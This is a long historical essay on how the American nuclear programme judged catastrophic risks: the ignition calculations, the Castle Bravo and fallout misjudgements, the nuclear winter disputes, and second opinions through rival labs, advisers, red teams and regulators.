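People still use the atmospheric scare as a warning about other technologies. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher, commenting on a petition about the pace of AI development, wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead with the test anyway. This popular version misstates the history. Teller raised the question three years before Trinity, and Bethe answered it within days at most, if the participants remembered correctly. Popular accounts often mention that Enrico Fermi took bets at the test site on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe explained this as a joke to relieve the tension, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also places the betting after physicists knew that ignition was impossible.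 On the morning of the test, Bethe worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

On the last page of LA-602, three of the physicists asked for more work and admitted how little experimental support they had, so it goes too far to say that they had shown the risk to be zero. Accelerator measurements supplied that support in the 1950s, years after the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

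The correction doesn't affect Ord's objection, because he never claims that the team gambled. He asks how often physicists of this calibre make a serious mistake in a calculation of this kind. He argues that we should demand a less than 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, and he doubts the team could have met that standard, because the same laboratory badly misjudged the yield of its Castle Bravo bomb in 1954. One known failure out of an unknown number of calculations can't establish an error rate, and the team had deliberately exaggerated the danger in LA-602 at every step they could identify. But nobody outside the group could say whether they had identified all the steps.

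Ord suggests two things the project could have done without breaking secrecy. It could have told a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including that even a tiny remaining chance of ignition was too large. It could also have given the problem to a second group of atomic scientists, without showing them the first group's reasoning, to see whether they found the same grounds for safety. Neither would have taken much work. Bethe's first answer may have taken him an hour, and the project had three years before the test.

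## Fallout and nuclear winter: dangers the weapons programme underestimated or missed

The physicists who ruled out a burning atmosphere had a specific reaction to examine and could exaggerate it in their calculations. The weapons programme did worse with radioactive fallout, which it knew about but underestimated, and with the possibility that smoke from burning cities could cool the Earth, which it overlooked. Scientists outside the weapons laboratories began to work out this cooling effect only in 1982.

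### Castle Bravo and the lithium explanation

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. Castle Bravo remains the most powerful American nuclear test.

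A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a fusion fuel. Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Tritium decays too quickly to store for long, so the bomb makes its own as it explodes: a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6 and breaks it into helium and tritium. About 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert, according to the usual account of the accident. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 too:

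lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

The tritium is extra fuel, and the slower neutron can go on to make more of it from lithium-6.

This account is probably wrong, though it appears in popular histories and in internal Los Alamos documents. Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. One of the first peer-reviewed papers on the reaction came out on the day of the test. Its estimate of how often the reaction happens was about a seventh of the modern value, partly because it covered only one of the possible routes. By July the laboratory had a figure close to today's. But when Bates and Chadwick's group simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got a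 similar answer for the same problem with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Outsiders can't check this, because the published paper reports the result without the calculation. Still, the two scientists had little to gain from replacing a well-understood mistake with an unidentified one. Ord cited Bravo as evidence that even the best weapons physicists make serious errors. The new finding makes his example somewhat more worrying, because the experts misidentified their own mistake for seventy years.

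The Bravo prediction was a best guess. Anyone deciding which islands to evacuate needed a worst-case estimate, like the 1946 calculation for ignition.

### The people under the cloud

Bravo exploded close to the surface of a coral reef. The fireball drew in pulverised coral, radioactive fission products condensed on it, and the wind carried the mixture east. The unexpectedly high yield made the fallout worse but doesn't fully explain it. Forecasters had reported the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable, and the commanders went ahead with the test.

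White ash fell on Rongelap Atoll, where 64 people were living. By the time American ships evacuated them about two days later, they had received an estimated 175 rads, roughly half the dose that kills one person in two. Many lost hair and developed skin burns. Most of those who were under ten at the time developed thyroid nodules over the following decades. The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

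The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the bombs and ran the tests, was also the body that explained the fallout to the American public. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because of this kind of double role. On 11 March 1954 the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" during a "routine atomic test", and that all were well. At the end of the month its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that the radiation reaching the United States from tests was far below any level that could harm people. He also suggested that the *Lucky Dragon* must have been inside the danger zone. The AEC took almost a year to disclose that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed shelter or prompt evacuation to survive.

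The AEC had a legitimate reason to say little about the fallout, since the Soviet Union could learn from its composition how the bomb worked. It also wanted to protect its programme from public alarm, and outsiders could not tell which motive was keeping it quiet in a given case.

### Reading the bomb from its ash

Secrecy about fallout failed because the fallout landed on people outside the weapons programme. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* and published their findings, including a surprising amount of uranium-237.

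The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944 and was working in London, inferred how the bomb worked from the uranium-237 in its fallout. Uranium-237 forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of a nucleus of ordinary uranium-238. Few of the neutrons from fission are fast enough, but those from the fusion of deuterium and tritium are, so the bomb must have had a large amount of uranium-238 near its fusion fuel. Fast neutrons also split uranium-238, which releases energy and leaves highly radioactive fragments. Rotblat concluded that the bomb worked in three steps, fission, fusion and then fission again, and that the last step produced most of the energy and most of the fallout. Ralph Lapp, another Manhattan Project physicist, reached a similar conclusion in the United States, and both published in 1955.

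Fission produced about 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons, several hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This mattered to the public because fusion itself leaves few long-lived radioactive products, so people could reasonably have expected a hydrogen bomb to be fairly clean for its size.

Rotblat and Lapp had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, because they had once worked on nuclear weapons, but they no longer depended on the programme. They also had data that the AEC hadn't chosen to release, which they got because a fishing boat happened to be downwind of a test. Without that data, their expertise would have been much less useful.

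### Two reports on the same day

Other outsiders disputed how the fallout would affect people. Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, objected in 1954 to Strauss's claim that the radiation was too weak to do harm. Geneticists thought that even the smallest dose to the reproductive cells caused some additional mutations.

Strauss and Sturtevant could agree about the dose and still disagree about the harm. If fallout gave each person an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of serious illness (an invented figure), hardly anyone would change their plans. But about 2.7 billion people were alive in the mid-1950s, so about 27,000 more of them would fall seriously ill, and nobody could identify which illnesses the tests had caused.

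In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council published reports on radiation on the same day. Both found that fallout from the tests so far had added little to the radiation people received. The American geneticists estimated the fallout dose at about 0.1 roentgens over thirty years, compared with about 3 from medical X-rays and about 4 from natural sources. They also said any dose, however small, could cause genetic harm. The British committee warned that if testing increased, strontium-90, which collects in bone, could approach harmful levels within the lifetime of some people then living.

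The AEC was therefore roughly right about the average dose but wrong to call it harmless. The 1956 estimates have proved fairly accurate. At its peak in 1963, when the main nuclear powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, the average person's annual dose from fallout was only about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. This average has little bearing on what happened at Rongelap.

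Neither committee was fully independent of the people it was checking. The Rockefeller Foundation, not the AEC, paid for the American study, but much of the fallout data came from the AEC. A former head of the AEC's biology and medicine division also chaired the study's pathology panel. These ties probably didn't distort the main findings, because the British reached similar ones and the American geneticists openly contradicted Strauss.

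### A danger from someone else's field

Bomb builders expected fallout, but they had little reason to follow the science that revealed the threat to the climate. In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, were studying what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere when they realised that the fires could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. Toon, Robock and Turco recall in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008) how two of them extended this work with colleagues and arrived at "nuclear winter". The 1983 paper by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan became known as TTAPS, from the authors' initials. Turco worked for a defence contractor, but the group's methods came largely from research on volcanic dust and the atmosphere of Mars.

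Nuclear winter would start with burning cities. Wood, plastic and oil burn incompletely and release soot, also called black carbon. Heat carries the soot upwards. If the soot stops in the lower atmosphere, rain removes most of it within weeks. But soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so soot that starts high enough can keep rising into the stratosphere, where there is no rain, and stay there for years. There it heats the stratosphere, which speeds the destruction of ozone, and blocks sunlight, which cools the surface. Crops could then fail even in countries that were not bombed.

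TTAPS estimated that a war using several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Later studies softened the most extreme forecasts but still found catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The most prominent critics worked at weapons laboratories, above all Edward Teller at Livermore. He said there were too many unknowns for anyone to be sure, but didn't flatly deny that the Earth might cool.

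Nobody had a bounding argument for nuclear winter like the one Teller had helped to write in 1946. If the burden of proof falls on people who say a war would not wreck the climate, the unknowns Teller cited are a reason for alarm, but he treated them as a reason to withhold judgement.

### Why war planners left out fire

Predicting nuclear winter required thinking about fire, which American war planners mostly left out of their damage estimates even though they knew it had destroyed much of Hiroshima. The sociologist Lynn Eden tried to explain the omission in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*. In the Second World War, the American air force saw its job as hitting particular factories and rail yards with high explosives. After the war it hired engineers who understood how buildings fail under pressure, paid for blast tests, and gave each type of target a number for its vulnerability to blast.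 Each of these steps made the next blast calculation easier. Planners had no comparable routine for fire and came to regard it as unpredictable. In Eden's view, the organisation had become good at calculating blast damage and had stopped noticing the question of fire damage, rather than deliberately hiding it.

One objection is that the planners may have been right to leave fire out of their damage estimates. How far fire spreads depends on the weather, the materials and the contents of the buildings, and a planner who must guarantee a target's destruction should count only the effects he can rely on. Eden replies that blast is uncertain too, and that fire seemed so unpredictable partly because nobody had funded the research. That research eventually began. *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires* (Brode and Small, 1986) used historical fires to illustrate how large fires behave, and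 other work in the same period aimed to add fire to the military's damage estimates. According to Eden, the military nearly adopted a method for doing this but then dropped it.

The objection has since gained some support. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models still can't reliably predict how fires would start and spread in cities, which is some evidence that the problem is hard as well as neglected.

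But the objection covers only one use of the estimates. Although leaving out fire is cautious when planners want to know whether a bomb will destroy its target, it makes estimates of deaths and smoke too low. Planners who routinely assess target destruction could easily reuse the same numbers for deaths or smoke without noticing that the omission was no longer cautious.

### The Los Alamos study and its critics

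Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) estimated that such a war could put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. It projected the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years, ozone losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas, and growing seasons up to 40 days shorter.

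Four years later a Los Alamos team simulated the same war and found no nuclear winter (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*). The simulated fires produced a similar amount of soot, about 3.7 million tonnes, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove. The cooling was much smaller and stood out from normal variation only in the first five years.

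| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the fires | Estimated from population density | Measured in a suburb of Atlanta |
| Height of the soot | Set in advance at about 9 to 13.5 km | Calculated with a fire model, mostly below 12 km |
| Heat from moisture condensing in the smoke | Allowed for in the choice of height | Left out |
| Time for soot to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |

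The two teams used the same climate model but disagree about how high the soot would rise, which depends on the fire. When the Los Alamos team gave the model 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that Mills and his colleagues had chosen, it produced similar cooling.

Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen argued in a 2019 critique that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The worst case is a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides. By one rule of thumb, this takes at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground. The critics calculated that the Atlanta suburb had about 9 kilograms per square metre, and only 1.4 in the area that would burn. Atlanta was used partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. The critics also objected that the simulation lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima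 and Hamburg burned for hours. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) sets out both sides of the dispute.

The Los Alamos scientists conceded in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) that their simulation hadn't produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in South Asian cities, because concrete doesn't burn and collapsed buildings would smother the flames. They also thought a short simulation was enough, because most of the soot that can rise high does so early. When they repeated the simulation with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot roughly doubled. With 720 kilograms it rose only about sixfold, which they attributed to the fire running short of oxygen.

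### How much is there to burn?

The amount of soot is the product of four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes soot

Mills and his colleagues assumed that each of a hundred bombs would burn 13 square kilometres, or 1,300 in total, and that rain would remove a fifth of the soot on the way up. The fires would have to produce 6.25 million tonnes of soot for 5 million to remain. If all the fuel burned and 2 per cent of it became soot, each square metre would need to hold about 240 kilograms of fuel.

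The high estimates start from 11 tonnes of fuel for each resident of a city in a rich country, and half that in poorer ones. Surveys of real buildings make those figures look too high. The National Academies cite an inventory of 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, India, which held an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. At that density, 5.5 tonnes per person would take up 183 square metres of floor, far more than most people in South Asian cities have at home. Shops, factories, vehicles and fuel tanks add to the total, but they would have to add a great deal to make up the difference.

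The same survey also casts doubt on the Los Alamos team's case. If three-storey buildings with Kanpur's fuel density covered half the ground, there would be 45 kilograms of fuel per square metre, enough for a firestorm by the rule of thumb and about five times the average for the Atlanta suburb. At that density, the formula above gives a little under 1.2 million tonnes of soot before rain removes any. These rough estimates rest on one small survey from the early 1990s, but they suggest the true amount of fuel lies between the two teams' assumptions. A dense city might have enough fuel to send smoke high but not enough to make 5 million tonnes of soot.

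The Los Alamos scientists described their soot estimate as an upper bound because they assumed that all the fuel consumed turned into soot, which exaggerates the amount considerably. But the study as a whole doesn't put an upper bound on the danger, because other assumptions, especially the low fuel and the dry air, made the danger look smaller. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in rising smoke, and this may matter more than anything else in the dispute. In the tropics, a dry plume would have to be about 60 °C hotter than its surroundings at a height of one kilometre to reach the stratosphere. Dry firestorms in simulations fall short of this by a factor of two or more, while moist ones reach the stratosphere. Moisture also produces rain, which washes out a still unknown amount of soot. The critics haven't shown that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere either,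 because Mills and his colleagues put it there at the start of their simulation.

Evidence from the cities burned in the Second World War doesn't settle the question. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for cooling after American air raids burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities in 1945, but found the records too uncertain to detect any. The burned area was about a third of that in the India–Pakistan scenario, and the fires were spread over six months rather than one short war.

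### Does it matter who employs the scientists?

Ross, a historian, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interests explain much of this disagreement, because nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back, and the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike available. He also criticises the laboratories for not working with their civilian colleagues. But he acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral. Sagan, for example, openly used nuclear winter to argue against a first-strike strategy.

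*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) is an important exception to this pattern. It covers the same India–Pakistan war, and its lead author worked at Livermore. According to ZME Science, the study found cooling of about 1 to 1.5 °C if the fires burned dense cities, and little or none if they burned suburbs. It took the figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from earlier studies, so it offers little evidence about whether that amount is right. It does support the critics' view that the amount of fuel affects how high the smoke rises. A reader who dismissed every study from a weapons laboratory would have missed this evidence.

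Congress asked the National Academies to review the question, and their report came out in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the study. The committee had access to classified information on how nuclear explosions and fires produce smoke. It did no modelling of its own, its remit excluded fallout, and it mostly avoided saying which earlier studies were more credible. It called for several teams to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do, so that differences in the results would reveal differences in the models. At the launch, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

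Shared scenarios would help, because much of the present dispute comes from two teams simulating fires in different cities. But the committee also wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration to bring together the experts who write the war scenarios and to coordinate better maps of the material in cities that could burn. These inputs are among those that most affect the result, and the agency has a stake in that result. A United Nations panel with its own mandate to study the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

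## Rival laboratories, cleared advisers and a separate regulator: second opinions in the nuclear programme

In 1952 the United States opened a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. This gave it a permanent version of the second team that Ord thought the Manhattan Project could have used to check its work. By then the government was also taking advice from scientists who held security clearances but didn't work for the weapons programme, and in the 1970s it created a separate regulator for civilian reactors. Each step gave technical work a judge who could understand it without being responsible for it, though some of these judges had little power to make anyone act on their findings.

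### A second weapons laboratory

Teller and others founded Livermore mainly because they thought Los Alamos was doing too little about the hydrogen bomb. But a second laboratory also reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore's charter told it to work on designs that were deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but later ones began to work in 1955. The two laboratories met in more than 50 formal design competitions before the Cold War ended.

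The laboratories seldom reviewed each other's work formally in those years, because they could test a design by exploding it. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. One exception to the lack of formal review was Livermore's X-ray laser, which would have used a nuclear explosion to power a laser beam and which Los Alamos showed was infeasible. Los Alamos had the knowledge to check Livermore's claims and no stake in their being true, a combination that is rare in a secret field.

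Since the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories have relied much more on review. Each takes part in roughly 800 reviews a year, about half of them entirely internal. Since about 2008, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have also asked a team from the other laboratory to assess their warheads every year. The two laboratories use different computer codes and, at least in 2015, used different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. In Goldman's terms, these differences give their agreement some weight, because a mistake in one code need not appear in the other. When their answers differ, the laboratories look for the reason, and the National Academies found that this had settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium.

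The National Academies define a peer as someone independent of the work under review who could have done it, which is close to what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. By this standard JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on secret matters, does not carry out peer review, because its members may have no background in nuclear weapons. Yet two of the best examples in the Academies' report came from people who did not meet this standard. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, made a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal. Its own reviews missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's weapons establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a method for studying how plutonium ages, which both design laboratories adopted. The laboratories picked these examples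 themselves, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

One objection is that Los Alamos and Livermore are too alike to check each other. The same agency funds both, staff move between them, and both gain if the government wants new warheads. A Livermore reviewer has good reason to notice that a Los Alamos warhead might fizzle, but much less reason to question an assumption that brings money to both laboratories. The two laboratories don't always agree, and their studies of nuclear winter reached different results. But the objection is strongest on the questions that matter most to outsiders, such as whether the country needs a given weapon.

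Rivalry also makes cooperation harder. Washington Monthly describes early resentment at Los Alamos, where scientists had run the tests that led to the hydrogen bomb and then saw Livermore get most of the credit. In a later contest to design a replacement warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting with officials from the agencies running the contest. Both designs improved, but the bad feeling remained in 2015. The annual cross-reviews avoid this by reporting only to the director who asked for them, with no funding at stake. This probably makes the reviewers franker and their hosts less defensive, but it also means that the public never sees the findings.

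Some observers told a National Academies committee that the laboratories were becoming too similar as they shared codes and staff. The committee wanted them to keep separate methods. It also worried that within about a decade, neither laboratory would have anyone who had designed a warhead and seen it tested. It called peer review "healthy and robust" but design competition weak, and therefore recommended new contests in which teams would build prototypes that never entered the stockpile. Physics Today pointed out that such a programme might raise fears of a new weapon, as the replacement warhead had. If only people who have designed warheads can judge them, a country has to continue designing warheads to have qualified judges. Congress ordered the study, but the weapons agency sponsored it, and this recommendation would have brought the agency's laboratories more work.

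### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers from outside the agency. Oppenheimer, who had left Los Alamos after the war, chaired it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Their main objection was that the weapon had no upper limit on its power and would chiefly be useful for killing civilians. Six members thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned it just as strongly but wanted the country to seek a joint pledge with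 other nations not to develop it.

Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed the crash programme, but on 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. The committee's technical estimate proved fairly accurate. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the meeting. The design the committee had considered never worked, and the bomb became practical only when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951. The committee's policy advice is much harder to judge. Soviet scientists were already working on fusion weapons in 1949, so American restraint might have achieved nothing, but nobody tested whether the Soviet Union would accept a pledge.

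The decision to build the bomb was only partly technical, so rejecting this advice was not in itself a failure of the advisory system. The system suffered more from Oppenheimer's later treatment. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his security clearance. The charges covered his past associations with communists, his false statements to wartime security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

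A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC upheld the result four to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire. The commissioners in the majority cited his character and associations and denied relying on his views about the bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

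Oppenheimer lost his clearance for more than giving unwelcome advice. He had lied to security officers, and Rabi, who had opposed the bomb just as strongly, succeeded him as the committee's chairman. But other advisers had now seen the government list his advice among the charges against him. An adviser on secret work has access only for as long as the government allows it, and can't legally take the argument to the public. Nobody knows how many advisers kept quiet after 1954 to protect their access, but if some did, agreement among those who still spoke became weaker evidence.

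### Sandia's warnings and the Drell panel

Some of the most persistent criticism of American warheads came from inside the programme. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Defense Department required the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any accident.

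Engineers at Sandia designed a system in 1972 to meet the accident limit. It encloses the parts that fire the bomb behind a barrier, which power can cross only through two switches called strong links. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other closes when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, is needed for detonation and is designed to fail early in a fire, before the heat can defeat the strong links. Tests gave the engineers confidence that each strong link would wrongly let power through less than once in a thousand accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

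1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The calculation depends on the switches failing independently. If a fire that defeats one switch has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating the other, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted level.

Older bombs had no such system. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed them and concluded that no one could predict whether they would be safe in a fire or crash. In 1974 Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the AEC about the safety of aircraft-delivered weapons in the stockpile, in a letter reprinted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. Over the next fifteen years Sandia's engineers briefed more than 5,000 people, using charred circuit boards to show how fire could open new paths for electricity. New weapons received the safety system from 1977,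 but the government didn't begin modifying old ones until 1984. The SRAM-A, an older missile, stayed on bombers that stood ready beside runways, where another aircraft might crash into them.

In 1990 the problem became public, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers that June. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate: Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), largely supported the Sandia engineers. It found that nobody had dealt with serious issues that "had been known for at least a decade". Only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern electrical system, and only 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to go off in a crash and scatter plutonium. The panel also reported that three-dimensional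 computer models had recently shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than the older two-dimensional models had suggested.

The newest warheads, the W88s on the navy's Trident II missile, used conventional explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading a submarine, the motor might set off the warheads. In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported Cheney's assurance that the W88 was safe and met all current explosive safety standards. The panel replied in effect that nobody had the data to show this. With production halted, it recommended an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile.

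A safer design had been available in 1983, but it would have reduced the missile's performance. With insensitive explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, give up some explosive yield, or lose perhaps 10 per cent of its range. A safer fuel in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. Officials at the time judged that, because submarine bases are isolated, the safety gain was too small to justify these losses. Their choice depended on how much they valued a longer range as well as on the accident risk.

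Drell, Foster and Townes wrote that it was "physically impossible" to confirm figures like the one-in-a-million standard for every contingency, because nobody can model every part of a weapon or foresee every type of accident. They wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a system was safe, and they wanted "red teams" to look for dangers the designers had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore would each chair reviews of the other's designs, and no member of a weapon's development team could sit on its red team. The red team could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. The existing committees lacked this independence. The military service that would use the weapon always chaired them, and most members reported to it, so raising an objection could harm their careers.

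Much changed afterwards, though not all of it because of the panel. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group with no reason to flatter the programme, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War made those retirements much easier. In 2003, thirteen years after the panel asked for red teams, Congress made them part of the annual warhead assessments. The W88 stayed in service with conventional explosive.

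The episode also suggests that builders can gain by calling their technology unsafe, since safer warheads would need tests, and tests would keep the laboratories busy. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who favoured arms control, noted that the laboratories had made warhead safety their leading argument against a ban on nuclear tests. They had earlier argued that a ban would be hard to verify, and then that untested warheads might become unreliable. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel compared the Drell panel's advice with that of Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore. Kidder largely agreed about the existing defects but thought a modest number of tests would be enough to deal with them. He doubted that the entirely new designs the panel wanted to study would be worth the cost. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder also pointed out that the nuclear safety record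 was "perfect". That record did not refute the panel's concerns, just as the shuttle's record before Challenger had not refuted the engineers' concerns.

Peurifoy and his colleagues had contributory expertise, full access and a sound argument, but they still needed sixteen years to get the SRAM-A off the runways. Their superiors could understand the danger once they saw it, but fixing old bombs competed for money with building new ones.

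### The hearings on reactor cooling

The AEC had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as license it, and in the early 1970s its own staff began to doubt publicly whether it was doing the licensing properly. The dispute was about what would happen if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. The chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps would have to flood the core within minutes to keep the fuel from melting.

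Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system in a full-sized reactor accident, so the AEC relied on computer models. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated mock-up, and most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The AEC argued that the mock-up was too unlike a real reactor to prove anything. It issued interim safety rules in 1971 and held about 125 days of public hearings on them between January 1972 and July 1973.

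Henry Kendall, a particle physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, led the questioning for a coalition of citizens' groups. Neither had designed a reactor, but they obtained internal documents and could cross-examine specialists under oath, including people from the AEC's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that he had serious doubts about the rules and named more than two dozen other specialists who shared them. Two members of the AEC's licensing staff had already warned in 1971 that the available knowledge was a poor basis for granting licences. Kendall and Ford had enough interactional expertise to ask the right questions, and most of the answers came from insiders with contributory expertise.

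In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit on how hot the metal around the fuel could get in a calculated accident, from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 °C). It also required companies to use several pessimistic assumptions in their calculations, as a bounding argument does. In December 1978, during a deliberate loss of coolant at a test reactor in Idaho, the core stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The cooling worked better in that test than many of the critics had feared, but they had been right that the AEC lacked evidence for its confidence.

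Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the AEC ceased to exist the following January. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while another agency took research, promotion and the weapons laboratories. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory branch, so they kept their knowledge and many of their habits. The main change was that their leaders no longer had to promote the industry. Nuclear weapons got no such regulator, which is partly why the Drell panel still found customers reviewing their own weapons in 1990.

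### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Before it was abolished, the AEC commissioned the first thorough estimate of how often reactors would have serious accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400. His team studied two reactors in detail. Since no large commercial reactor had melted down, they calculated the probability of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves failed and people made mistakes.

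A simplified example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. The analyst draws a "fault tree" that works backwards from "no emergency cooling" to the failures that could cause it. If several things must fail together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

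| Failures included in the tree | Chance that cooling fails when needed | Chance of a meltdown per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| As above, or a power supply shared by both pumps fails (1 in 1,000) | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| As above, or operators wrongly turn both pumps off (1 in 100) | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 90,000 |

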